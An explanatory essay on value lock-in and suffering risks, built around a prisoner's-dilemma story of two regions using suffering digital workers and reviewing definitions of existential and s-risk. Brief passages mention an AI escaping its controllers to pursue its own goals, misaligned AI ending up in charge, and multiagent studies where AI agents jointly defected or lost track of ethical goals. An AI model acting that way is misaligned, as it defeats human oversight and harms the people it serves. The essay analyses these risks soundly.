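# Value lock-in and s-risk: how a coordination failure while values are being locked in could produce astronomical suffering

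## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Value lock-in is a state in which the values that shape the long-term future can no longer change, or can change only with great difficulty. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. People who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence discuss both because very capable AI might let one generation decide how everything after it goes. The claim is that during the years when such choices could become practically irreversible (the lock-in period), people could lock in a future that contains astronomical suffering. This could happen even if their AI systems obey them, voters decide what the systems do, and hardly anyone wants the result.

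Suppose two regions, North and South, are about to settle other planets. Each has a very powerful AI that carries out whatever its own voters decide. The cheapest workers available are minds running on computers, and these minds suffer badly. A region that uses them will claim most of the new territory if the other region abstains. Voters in both regions dislike the idea, and nearly all of them would prefer a future with no such workers to one where both regions use them. But each electorate votes only on its own region's workers, and neither wants to abstain alone, so both vote yes. The AIs carry out both votes, and the settlers spread too far for anyone to call them back, which makes the arrangement permanent.

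### Obedience, votes and digital minds

In this argument, an aligned AI is one that does what its legitimate controllers intend, whether or not those intentions are good. Some writers use "aligned" to mean that an AI has good values, but under that definition the claim comes close to contradicting itself. Ajeya Cotra uses the narrower definition in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*. She takes perfect alignment to mean only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, and she thinks this is not enough to make AI good for the world.

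Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an AI should be judged against a target that people fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what the person could have known at the time. The Northern AI meets that standard, because its voters told it to use the workers and it did. A sceptic could object that both AIs in the story were misaligned because nobody intended the final state of affairs. Großmann replies that if people may work out the intention after they have seen the damage, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and "misaligned" then just means that things went badly. One might still expect a decent assistant to warn the voters first, but whether a warning would help depends on the game the two regions are in.

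Democratic control is an arrangement in which votes, or a rule that combines everyone's wishes, set the AI's goals. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, distinguishes a single AI whose actions people vote on from a single AI controlled by a democratic government. Voting on the AI's actions is the most direct form of democratic control, and control through an elected government is less direct. The essay uses "democratizing AI" to mean making sure that many people have access to AI, which spreads power without any collective decision. It considers this less bad than many other plans, but warns that many superintelligent agents with different goals could cause tremendous suffering through war or through threats they carry out.

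In the story, each region has full democratic control of its own AI, but nobody has democratic control of what the two AIs do together. A single electorate voting once on both regions would have chosen the ban, so an argument against having a single electorate has to rest on faults in voting itself.

A digital mind is a mind running on a computer, which could suffer if it is conscious. According to the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on these risks, only some theories of consciousness allow for conscious digital minds, and philosophers dispute the matter. Digital minds matter here mostly because there could be so many of them. They also have no vote, and *On democratizing ASI* argues more broadly that liberties for humans don't automatically help beings who cannot assert rights. If no digital mind can ever suffer, the story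 of North and South fails, and the claim is weaker but could still hold. The Center also considers a case that doesn't involve digital minds, in which settlers spread wildlife to other planets and so repeat there the predation and disease of Earth's evolutionary history.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone making the choices than another outcome they could have reached by acting together. In this case, the voters make the choices. The suffering of the digital workers makes the outcome terrible, but it is a coordination failure because the voters themselves would have preferred a different outcome.

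The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Let the new territory be worth 8 in all. If both regions make the same choice, each gets 4. If one uses digital workers and the other bans them, the user gets 6 and the other gets 2. Now take 1 off both scores for each region that uses the workers, because voters dislike the suffering wherever it happens. North's score comes first in each pair:

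| | South bans | South uses |
|---|---|---|
| **North bans** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **North uses** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South bans, North gets 4 by banning and 5 by using. If South uses, North gets 1 by banning and 2 by using. So North does better by using, whatever South does. The same is true for South, so both use and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had banned.

That ending is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no one gains by changing their own alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the condition in symbols:

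$$u_i(a^*) \geq u_i(a'_i, a^*_{-i})$$

Here $u_i$ is the payoff to player $i$, $a^*$ is the full set of equilibrium strategies, $a'_i$ is any other action player $i$ could take, and $a^*_{-i}$ is what everybody else does in the equilibrium. For North, the condition is 2 ≥ 1. An outcome that meets this condition is stable, but it can still be bad. The mutual ban is the social optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff, at 8 compared with 4 in the equilibrium. It is not stable, though, because either region gains 1 by abandoning it.

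Whether there is a dilemma depends on the size of the deduction for suffering, *d*. Against a region that bans, a region does better by using if 6 − *d* is greater than 4. Against a region that uses, it does better by using if 4 − 2*d* is greater than 2 − *d*. Both conditions simplify to *d* being less than 2. Above 2, voters would rather lose territory than add to the suffering, so both regions ban. At zero, voters don't mind the suffering at all, so by their own values nothing has gone wrong. The dilemma exists only between 0 and 2, where voters mind the suffering but mind falling behind more. These voters did not want the result and would have voted for a binding ban on both regions if anyone had been able to offer one, though a critic might fairly say that they half accepted it.

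In the two-player game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs in each round form what game theorists call a Deadlock. Unsafe development earns each player more whatever the other does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn only 1, so both do better when neither plays safe. A prisoner's dilemma appears only when the risk of disaster that builds up over the race is counted. Two players who always play safe expect 59 each over the whole race, while two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both only if the chance of disaster exceeds roughly 13 per cent.

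A warning from a decent AI probably wouldn't be enough. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Robyn Dawes argued in 1980 that social dilemmas persist even when everyone fully understands the collective harm, unless something enforces an agreement. Repetition can sometimes substitute for enforcement. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair often cooperated. A player who expects more rounds has a reason to cooperate, because the other player can respond to a betrayal in the next one. There is no next round after a choice that locks in the future, but there may be many in the years before it, which is one reason not to rely on the one-shot game alone.

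### The five premises

The argument for the claim runs as follows.

1. People, or AI systems acting for them, could lock in values or rules.
2. Some of the futures that would last in this way contain astronomical suffering.
3. Groups can settle on results that nearly all their members reject.
4. Alignment and democratic control do not by themselves prevent this.
5. It could happen during the lock-in period.

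If all five hold, a coordination failure during the lock-in period could produce astronomical suffering, even if AI obeys its controllers and those controllers answer to voters.

For the first premise, the Center on Long-Term Risk uses the idea of a persistent state, a condition of the world that lasts for a very long time once entered. An AI with settled goals would have reason to protect them from change, so the first AI able to outcompete the others and resist human interference could begin such a state.

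History partly supports the second premise. *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that atrocities have occurred throughout human history, that past societies were often blind to their own, and that extreme suffering can exist alongside great abundance. Factory farming is the obvious modern example. By the Center's figures, people killed about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020, in a period of rising prosperity. These examples are not astronomical in scale, but they are evidence against the assumption that a rich and capable civilisation would contain no extreme suffering.

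The prisoner's dilemma is enough to show that the third premise could be true. Most of the dispute is about the fourth. Großmann defends a version of it with the slogan that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of individually aligned systems need not behave well as a group. He draws on several experiments. In one, De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned when it followed its own default opinion, and found that conformity could push a population towards the opposite opinion. In another, described on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, teams of AI agents split software projects into pieces and solved each piece in isolation, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds a result closer to North and South. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk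 to each other, they all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards.

These findings are only suggestive. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a defender of alignment can always blame a remaining flaw in the individual agents. The payoff table supports the fourth premise more strongly. Its AIs are perfectly obedient by stipulation, and the bad result still follows because obedient AIs act on the voters' incentives.

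The best reply is that the table is correct but the two regions could change it. Obedient, very capable AIs might be unusually good at designing and policing a treaty, and if both regions could trust that treaty, they would no longer face the dilemma. That seems right, but the premise still holds, because the enforceable agreement would be what prevents the disaster, and alignment would only make that agreement easier to build.

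The conclusion doesn't follow without the fifth premise, because two things can each be possible and yet exclude one another. A government could raise a tax next year or cut it, but not both. Similarly, perhaps nobody can lock in the future of a divided world, and a world united enough to do it would cooperate enough to avoid the bad result. In the story of North and South, distance removes this obstacle. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, the space between settled worlds could severely reduce their ability to coordinate, so a division might become permanent without anyone ruling over the whole.

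The conclusion is only that the outcome is possible, so someone could accept every premise and still think it extremely unlikely. The Center itself lists general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable. There is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future towards goals other than more suffering. The lack of evidence applies equally to deliberate cruelty and coordination failure, but the incentives are a weaker reason to doubt that a coordination failure could cause an s-risk, because nobody in the prisoner's dilemma has suffering as a goal.

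### Disobedient AI and dictators

This claim resembles two more familiar fears. In the first, an AI escapes its controllers and pursues its own goals, some of which might involve vast suffering. In the second, an AI perfectly obeys a tyrant. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats malevolent rulers as a separate source of s-risk, because sadism tends to occur with traits that incline people to seek power, and a cruel ruler with a secure position could keep causing suffering indefinitely.

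The cases differ in what would have averted the harm. Better alignment would have stopped the disobedient AI, but it might make the tyrant more dangerous by giving him a more reliable tool. Removing the tyrant, or keeping him from power, would have prevented the harm he caused. Neither remedy would help with North and South, because their AIs already obey and there is no villain to remove. Even if one whole electorate changed its vote, the other region would still use the workers, and the payoff for the electorate that changed would drop from 2 to 1.

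## Value lock-in: what could be fixed, how, and for how long

The settlers in the story of North and South make their arrangement permanent by travelling beyond the reach of anyone who might undo it. Real institutions have not been able to make themselves permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Advanced AI might remove many of the usual causes of collapse, though what it could make permanent depends on how we define lock-in.

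### Definitions

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defines "value lock-in" as an event that makes one value system, or a set of value systems, persist for an extremely long time. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which might cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical commentary on the book, lists the idea that society is easy to shape early and hard to change later among the contentious claims that MacAskill's case depends on.

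In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that losing humanity's potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. Those futures might contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He considers a future locked in when key aspects of it are "almost impossible to change".

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in by probability rather than impossibility, because it can be unclear for whom a change must be impossible. If a state is run by AI guards designed to dislike a certain reform, for example, the guards have the power to allow it but never will. Under the paper's definition, a feature of the world locks in at a given time if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The probabilities are those of an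 imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Global value lock-in is the special case in which all powerful actors hold values from a much reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

This definition has drawbacks too. Those who proposed it admit that it treats a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions the same way as a society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has reflected for so long. MacAskill adopts it anyway in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), but notes that no sharp line separates lock-in from other events with lasting, predictable effects.

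The three definitions apply differently to North and South. Under MacAskill's original definition, it is hard to say which value system has won, since no voter's values favour the result. Ord's definition fits better, because nobody can now change the outcome. The definition by probability also fits. Finnveden et al. give a similar example, in which independent groups send settlers in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. They count this as lock-in, though it need not be *value* lock-in.

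### Values, rulers and traps

The economist Robin Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that MacAskill conflates different things under the idea. It helps to distinguish locking in a set of values, a holder of power, or an equilibrium that no one's values endorse, whether or not one accepts Hanson's own view. An entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes a matching division by Ord, who sorts permanent dystopias by whether most, some or none of the people living in them want them.

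Most people may be content when values lock in. Nick Bostrom gives the example of a society that hands everything over to AI systems that turn out not to be conscious, leaving a thriving economy with nobody to enjoy it. If power locks in, the ruler's values can still change. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies might keep power forever, but a ruler can also give it away.

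An equilibrium can last even if no ruler enforces it and no majority is satisfied with it. Suppose AI perfectly preserves the values that the voters of North and South hold in the payoff table. Because those values never change, neither region ever gains a reason to stop using the workers unilaterally, and the coordination failure continues for as long as the game lasts.

This third kind matters most for the argument because, as the prisoner's dilemma showed, a trap can cause suffering that nobody wants. People's decency therefore protects against it less than it would against a tyrant.

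Both regions would leave the trap if their voters came to care enough about the suffering, or if a treaty became enforceable. The bad equilibrium can be permanent only if the voters' values stay roughly the same, or if the decision escapes their control because of distance or because machines keep carrying it out. So even a trap that nobody wants may depend on the same technology that would let a tyrant or a religion last forever.

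### Preserving a goal

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make extremely stable institutions feasible. They do not claim that anyone will build such institutions.

Writing preserves values badly. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology has created, and they didn't write enough for anyone to work out what they would have said. An AI system that had questioned its founders at length about hard cases could answer on their behalf, as could an emulation of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible. Both would be digital data, which copying protects extremely well.

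Suppose that each copy of one stored digit has a chance $p$ of flipping in a given period, independently of the others. With an odd number $n$ of copies and a majority vote, the chance of reading the wrong digit is

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $k$ is the number of copies that flip. If $p$ is 1 per cent, three copies give an error about once in 3,400 periods and five copies about once in 100,000. The chance of error falls exponentially as copies are added, and cleverer codes need far less duplication. Running a mind is harder than storing one, because mistakes can build up from one calculation to the next, but the same trick works: several machines do each piece of the calculation, and the most common answer goes on to the next piece. The duplication needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million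 operations to a million million merely doubles it.

This assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also spread copies around the world and replace any that it lost. Finnveden and his co-authors call this part of the argument solid, and it looks hard to dispute. But these safeguards preserve only what the institution started with, and it would have to apply its goals in a world that its founders never saw.

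### Interpreting and enforcing it

An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning might shift its goals. In humans, values seem hard to separate from habits and intuitions, and the same might be true of AGI. Under the proposed remedy, whenever a hard question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original stored mind, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The institution would also frequently reset the systems that do the daily work, or give them supervisors that had seen less of the world and could veto anything alarming.

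The weak point in consulting a preserved mind is the briefing. A revived James Madison would need to learn about two centuries of history before he could rule on digital minds, and whoever wrote the summary could influence his ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies, giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and treating disagreement as a warning sign. Another warning sign is a less informed copy objecting, after hearing a fair account of the new ruling, that the ruling breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. A majority vote among the copies can remove random drift but not a bias they all share, because their errors are then no longer independent.

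A sufficiently cautious institution could take the cruder option of avoiding the question. It could choose a safe but mediocre policy, block further inquiry into the troublesome idea, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technology altogether. That would probably work, but it would be a bad way to run a world that contained digital minds, because an institution that was wrong about whether its workers could suffer might stay stable because it never investigated.

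Another worry is philosophical: every institution that reflects seriously might end up with similar conduct wherever it started, for instance because some moral claims are objectively true. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that, in that case, only institutions that refuse some kinds of reflection could preserve a wide variety of values. Such convergence would make a terrible lock-in less likely, as long as reflection led to good conduct and people were willing to reflect.

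The enforcers might also be misaligned from the beginning. The reply is that lock-in needs only a fairly easy version of alignment, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution that had already banned its competitors could use slow and expensive methods of checking them. If developers fail even at that, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary human politics. This argument supports the claim that some set of values could be locked in, but not that those values would be human ones.

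The claim about North and South stipulates obedient AI, so the more pressing problem is that obedience alone doesn't lock in the present values of the AI's living controllers. They can still change their minds and tell it to do something else. To make a choice permanent, they have to do something they can't take back, such as ordering the AI to ignore later orders or sending it where no order can reach it. Alignment makes such an act more likely to work as intended, but it doesn't make the act wise.

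### Dominance, shocks and durations

The final step is to protect the institution from everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues assume either an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance or one that a large majority of the world's powers agree to create and arm. They then review what has caused states to fall in the past.

- **Foreign rivals.** Invaders ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Isolated Japan almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. A dominant world institution would have no such outsiders.
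- **Death.** New leaders and new generations bring new views. AI systems need not age. This effect may be small, however: in an analysis by Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if ageing disappeared.
- **New technology.** The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such upheavals would stop once people had invented everything important, and even before then an overwhelmingly dominant group could probably absorb them.
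- **Rebellion.** Coups need soldiers and officials to join in, or at least to stand aside. Loyal AI could do those jobs.

Sandberg's figure suggests that immortality alone would do little to keep a tyrant in power. Automation would matter more, because a regime whose army, power stations and police all run on loyal machines would no longer depend on its subjects' cooperation. It could also afford to watch them closely. By one estimate, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about ten dollars an hour at 2022 prices, and a rich post-AGI economy could make surveillance much cheaper. The regime would mainly need to prevent weapons capable of worldwide destruction, a rival institution of similar strength, and unauthorised departures into space.

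Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Ord puts the natural existential risk this century at around 1 in 10,000. The worst asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mostly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, and a civilisation of machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about cyberattacks, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many.

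The three authors are most confident about a span of millions of years on Earth, because an institution that accepted complete stagnation could avoid most of the situations that cause drift. Lasting billions of years would require leaving Earth or engineering on the scale of the solar system, since complex life here will probably die out within one or two billion years as the Sun changes. Alien civilisations might also appear. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and they put at least a 20 per cent probability on its feasibility. No experiment could check these judgements. But the argument about s-risk doesn't need a trillion years, because with enough digital minds, a far shorter period could contain more suffering than Earth's whole history.

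### Lock-in without a world government

Much of this applies best to a united world, but the present claim requires North and South to have some way of making their choices permanent while they remain divided.

Each region might lock in its own institutions. MacAskill points out that this could last indefinitely if each region kept a stable share of global power, as it would if the world became defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory was much easier than taking it. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage because attackers eventually found ways to overcome them, but space might be different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that attacking over such long distances would take a lot of resources, and that a defender could surround a star with dust, which would destroy almost anything arriving near the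 speed of light. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard treatment of the question, so this is weak support for the idea that lock-in would be permanent.

If they are right, whoever claims a star first may keep it. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every reachable galaxy, to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. This is the minimum energy, and it excludes what it would take to build the probes or slow them down. Still, it makes claiming distant galaxies early seem less far-fetched.

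Irrevocable commitments are another route to lock-in. Governments can break today's treaties when they become inconvenient. With advanced AI, two countries might build automated armies that obey a treaty rather than either government, or hand enforcement to an independent "treaty bot". MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such an agreement could persist even if both sides came to regret it. A country could also bind itself alone, for instance to retaliate automatically against an attack, and such commitments can serve as threats.

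Commitments can help North and South cooperate as well as trap them. Suppose North binds its AI to copy South's policy on the workers, and South can verify this. South then gets 4 if it bans the workers and 2 if it uses them, so it bans them, and North's AI does the same. Finnveden et al. argue more generally that AI systems built to pursue an agreed compromise could solve commitment problems.

Suppose instead that the regions sign a treaty before anyone knows that digital workers can suffer. The treaty obliges each region to supply these workers to a joint settlement project, and machines enforce it. Evidence of the suffering then emerges, and voters are horrified. The deduction for each region's workers rises to 3, so each region now scores 4 − 6 = −2, compared with 4 under a mutual ban. Both electorates want to stop and could easily agree to do so, but the machines still enforce the old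 treaty. A commitment that all parties regret can therefore persist even when their interests no longer conflict.

Such treaties are still some way off, because each side would have to verify what the other's military AI really aims at, and that requires a much better understanding of how these systems work inside. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances. Cautious negotiators would presumably also include an exit clause. The danger is greatest if they are in a hurry, or if each fears that the other would abuse it.

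### Why it might come soon and be short

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technological progress so much that a century's worth could fit into less than ten years. Global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive work. Once AI can replace human researchers, the combined research effort would grow at a rate closer to that of AI.

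To illustrate the predicted speed, the paper replays the century after 1925 ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People and parliaments don't speed up to match, so it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The forecast could easily be too fast, because laboratory experiments and construction take time however clever the researchers are, and the paper itself predicts that some fields will lag. But even half the predicted speed would leave little time for trial and error.

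Several of the changes they foresee would help a regime entrench itself. Dictators now depend on supporters who may desert them, but a ruler with one loyal AI model could save a snapshot of it and repeatedly replace the whole workforce with fresh copies. The turmoil might also push countries towards a world government, either because one of them pulls far ahead or because they all want help managing the technology. Its constitution could be drafted in a matter of months, yet might last for an extremely long time, because it would have no outside competition and loyal machines would enforce it.

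Leaders might lock in values without realising how much they were deciding. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. The government doesn't need the technology for permanent rule at the outset, so the point of no return could come before that technology exists and could look like an ordinary emergency measure. Finnveden and colleagues think that leaders might have to stabilise society to survive rapid change, and that extending the arrangement afterwards could be easy.

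Countries may be more willing to cooperate before anyone knows who will win the race to very powerful AI. Two countries that each had, say, a 20 per cent chance of total control might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share. Once the race is over, the winner no longer has that reason to share. The period when a fair deal is easiest to reach may therefore end before the lock-in period does.

MacAskill cites forecasts that put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Even a leading advocate of the idea of lock-in therefore expects most of the uncertainty to remain at the end of the century. Values could also stabilise gradually over hundreds of years, with no sharp moment of decision, which would give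 people much more time to notice a mistake.

### China's Hundred Schools of Thought

MacAskill's main historical example is ancient China. *What is value lock-in*, a video script by A Happier World based on his book, describes a long period of conflict, about 2,600 years ago, that also produced many philosophical experiments. Confucians, who taught respect for parents and obedience to authority, competed with Legalists, Mohists, Daoists and others. In 221 BCE the state of Qin, which favoured Legalism, finished conquering its rivals and began suppressing the other schools. Qin fell about fifteen years later. The Han dynasty then made Confucianism the official doctrine, and it remained central to Chinese government, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century.

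In a passage that Crooked Timber quotes, MacAskill says ideological change remained possible after this but became much harder. He thinks the whole world is now in a similar period of competition, which new technology could end. The critic replies that historians also call the earlier period the Warring States, and that its intellectual variety came with relentless war in a divided political system, as in Machiavelli's Italy.

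This case supports one part of the argument for lock-in. The competition between schools ended after one state had defeated all the others, roughly as one would expect if stable values need a dominant power behind them. It is much weaker evidence that locked-in values would be permanent. Qin controlled ideas harshly and barely outlasted its first emperor. Confucianism lasted far longer, but it changed a great deal and lost its official position after foreign powers and new technology had destabilized the empire. Those are two of the disturbances that AGI is supposed to remove, so the case is compatible with the theory but doesn't show that AGI could remove them.

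We also can't learn much about traps from this example, because it is mostly about rulers choosing a doctrine. The wars are perhaps a closer match for North and South, since the states kept fighting for more than two centuries and did enormous harm to nearly everybody. But the wars ended when one side won, which couldn't happen in a defence-dominant world.

### Language models and entrenched opinion

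Present AI systems offer a small piece of direct evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis: Stagnation by Algorithm* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to users, and later learn from text users wrote under their influence. This loop may entrench existing opinions, including false ones. The paper describes the loop mathematically, simulates it with language-model agents, and looks for signs of it in records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In those records, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

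This is consistent with the loop, but a new version can also change who uses the system and what they use it for. Less diverse conversations also fall short of fixed moral values. Users can still switch to another model, read a book or argue with a neighbour, and developers can retrain the system. The argument for permanent lock-in depends mostly on someone having the power to stop them, which nobody in the study had.

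However, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The same kind of system can apparently reinforce or loosen opinions, depending on what its developers and users do with it.

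## Suffering risk and existential risk: where they overlap and where they differ

A locked-in future need not be bad. Few people would call it a disaster if a civilisation permanently abolished torture. For disastrous futures, people who study the long term distinguish two main kinds of risk. An existential risk is a risk of losing most of what humanity could have achieved, and a suffering risk is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Many disasters would involve both. But a civilisation could also achieve nearly everything it hoped for while a small part of its population lived in torment. People easily overlook that possibility if they think the only outcomes are success and extinction.

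### Definitions of existential risk

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under both definitions, a world dictatorship that could never fall would be an existential catastrophe, even with billions of people alive.

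Both definitions measure how much value the future has lost. They put a lifeless planet and a galaxy filled with torture in the same category because each has lost everything worth having, even though most people would presumably prefer the lifeless planet.

In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom graded severity as "endurable" or "terminal". A recession is endurable because a country can recover from it, while death is terminal for the person who dies. He later added a "hellish" grade to his chart but gave no examples. Sotala and Gloor (2017) supply some in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. In one survey they cite, most of the severely ill hospital patients who answered rated being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Their answers were partly guesses about conditions they had not experienced, but some people do choose euthanasia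 where it is legal. Sotala and Gloor reason that if a person can suffer a fate worse than death, a civilisation can perhaps suffer one worse than extinction.

How large a loss is "drastic"? Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, offers several tests, one of which compares an event *C* with immediate, painless extinction, *X*. Let $E[V]$ be the expected value of the future, meaning its average value over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

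$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > \alpha\,(E[V] - E[V \mid X])$$

where $\alpha$ is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent, but thinks 50 would also be reasonable. The event must therefore cost more than that fraction of what extinction would cost. A similar definition, discussed on the forum LessWrong under the title *existential risk and existential hope definitions*, requires the loss of "most expected value", which is anything over half.

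The test can count the discovery of a catastrophe as a catastrophe. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world, and only its inner circle knows that its AI has made its rule permanent. When everyone else finds out years later, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the discovery has made nothing worse. Greaves therefore leans towards a version that counts only what an event would cause, not what it reveals. On that version, the catastrophe for North and South happens when the settlers can no longer be called back, before most of the suffering workers exist.

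Greaves also says that her definitions assume extinction would be very bad. The inequality gives absurd results for anyone who expects the future to contain more bad than good. If they value the future at −100 and extinction at 0, the right-hand side is −50 or −90. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than either, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. People who worry most about suffering therefore need a separate measure.

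### Definitions of suffering risk

Sotala and Gloor require an s-risk to threaten severe suffering that vastly exceeds all that has occurred on Earth so far. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, instead requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than currently exists, so even today's factory farms do not qualify.

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a looser phrase from Althaus and Gloor, "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and judges significance relative to the long-term future as a whole. On one more precise reading, an s-risk must be large relative to all the suffering we should already expect in the future.

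These definitions can give different answers about the same risk. Suppose all the suffering on Earth so far is one unit, and there is a 1 in 100 chance of a future containing 100 million units, and otherwise very little. Expected future suffering is then about a million units. Suppose there is also a separate danger, a mining settlement in the solar system whose digital workers would suffer a thousand units in total. This is clearly an s-risk when compared with Earth's past suffering, but it hardly counts when compared with expected future suffering, because it is only 0.1 per cent of that amount.

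The disagreement can also go the other way. If humanity seemed certain to die out soon, with only a tenth of a unit of suffering still to come, a threat of another half a unit would far exceed the suffering otherwise expected but still be less than Earth's past suffering.

The relative definition is useful for deciding what to work on because it picks out the dangers that make up most of the problem. But it also means that the mining settlement could stop being an s-risk simply because somebody discovered a worse danger elsewhere. The comparison with Earth's past doesn't depend on forecasts of other dangers, so it is better suited to asking what a coordination failure could cause.

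### Four possible futures

Existential catastrophe and astronomical suffering can occur together or separately:

| | No astronomical suffering | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe** | A virus kills everyone painlessly, and no other minds replace them | North and South settle everything within reach, and most minds there are suffering workers |
| **No existential catastrophe** | A hundred billion people live happily, with minimal suffering among animals and digital minds | Of $10^{20}$ people, 99.9% flourish and 0.1% live in torment |

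Extinction belongs in the top left only if nothing terrible follows it. An AI that killed everyone and then built machines that suffer would cause both kinds of disaster. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, describes the future with a hundred billion happy people and calls it "Common-sense utopia".

In the bottom right, 0.1 per cent of $10^{20}$ people is $10^{17}$. Roughly $10^{11}$ humans have ever been born, so that is about a million tormented lives for every human life so far. Even this might not exceed all past suffering if the countless insects that have lived on Earth could suffer. But the example could easily be larger, since Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds.

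Whether this future is an existential catastrophe depends on how bad torment is. Give each flourishing life a value of 1 and each tormented life a value of −*w*, and suppose that everyone would otherwise have flourished. Each tormented life then removes a good life and adds a bad one, so the fraction of value lost is

$$0.001 \times (1 + w)$$

If a tormented life is exactly as bad as a flourishing life is good, *w* is 1 and the loss is 0.2 per cent, which is too small to count as drastic. If *w* is 100, the loss is about 10 per cent. The loss passes Greaves's 50 per cent threshold when *w* exceeds 499 and her 90 per cent threshold when it exceeds 899. Above 999, the civilisation as a whole is worse than nothing. Two people who agree on every fact about this future could therefore put it in different rows of the table because they assign different values to *w*.

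Sotala and Gloor would call the case of the tormented minority an "astronomical suffering outcome". They reserve "net suffering outcome" for a time when people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber those with mostly happy ones. If that remains true when we count everyone who will ever live, they call it "pan-generational", and lock-in is an obvious way for a temporary imbalance to become permanent. These last two categories depend only on how many people are in each group, so a life that is slightly more bad than good counts as much as a life of torture. The tormented minority therefore doesn't qualify as a net suffering outcome, even for someone who thinks that *w* is a million.

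### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

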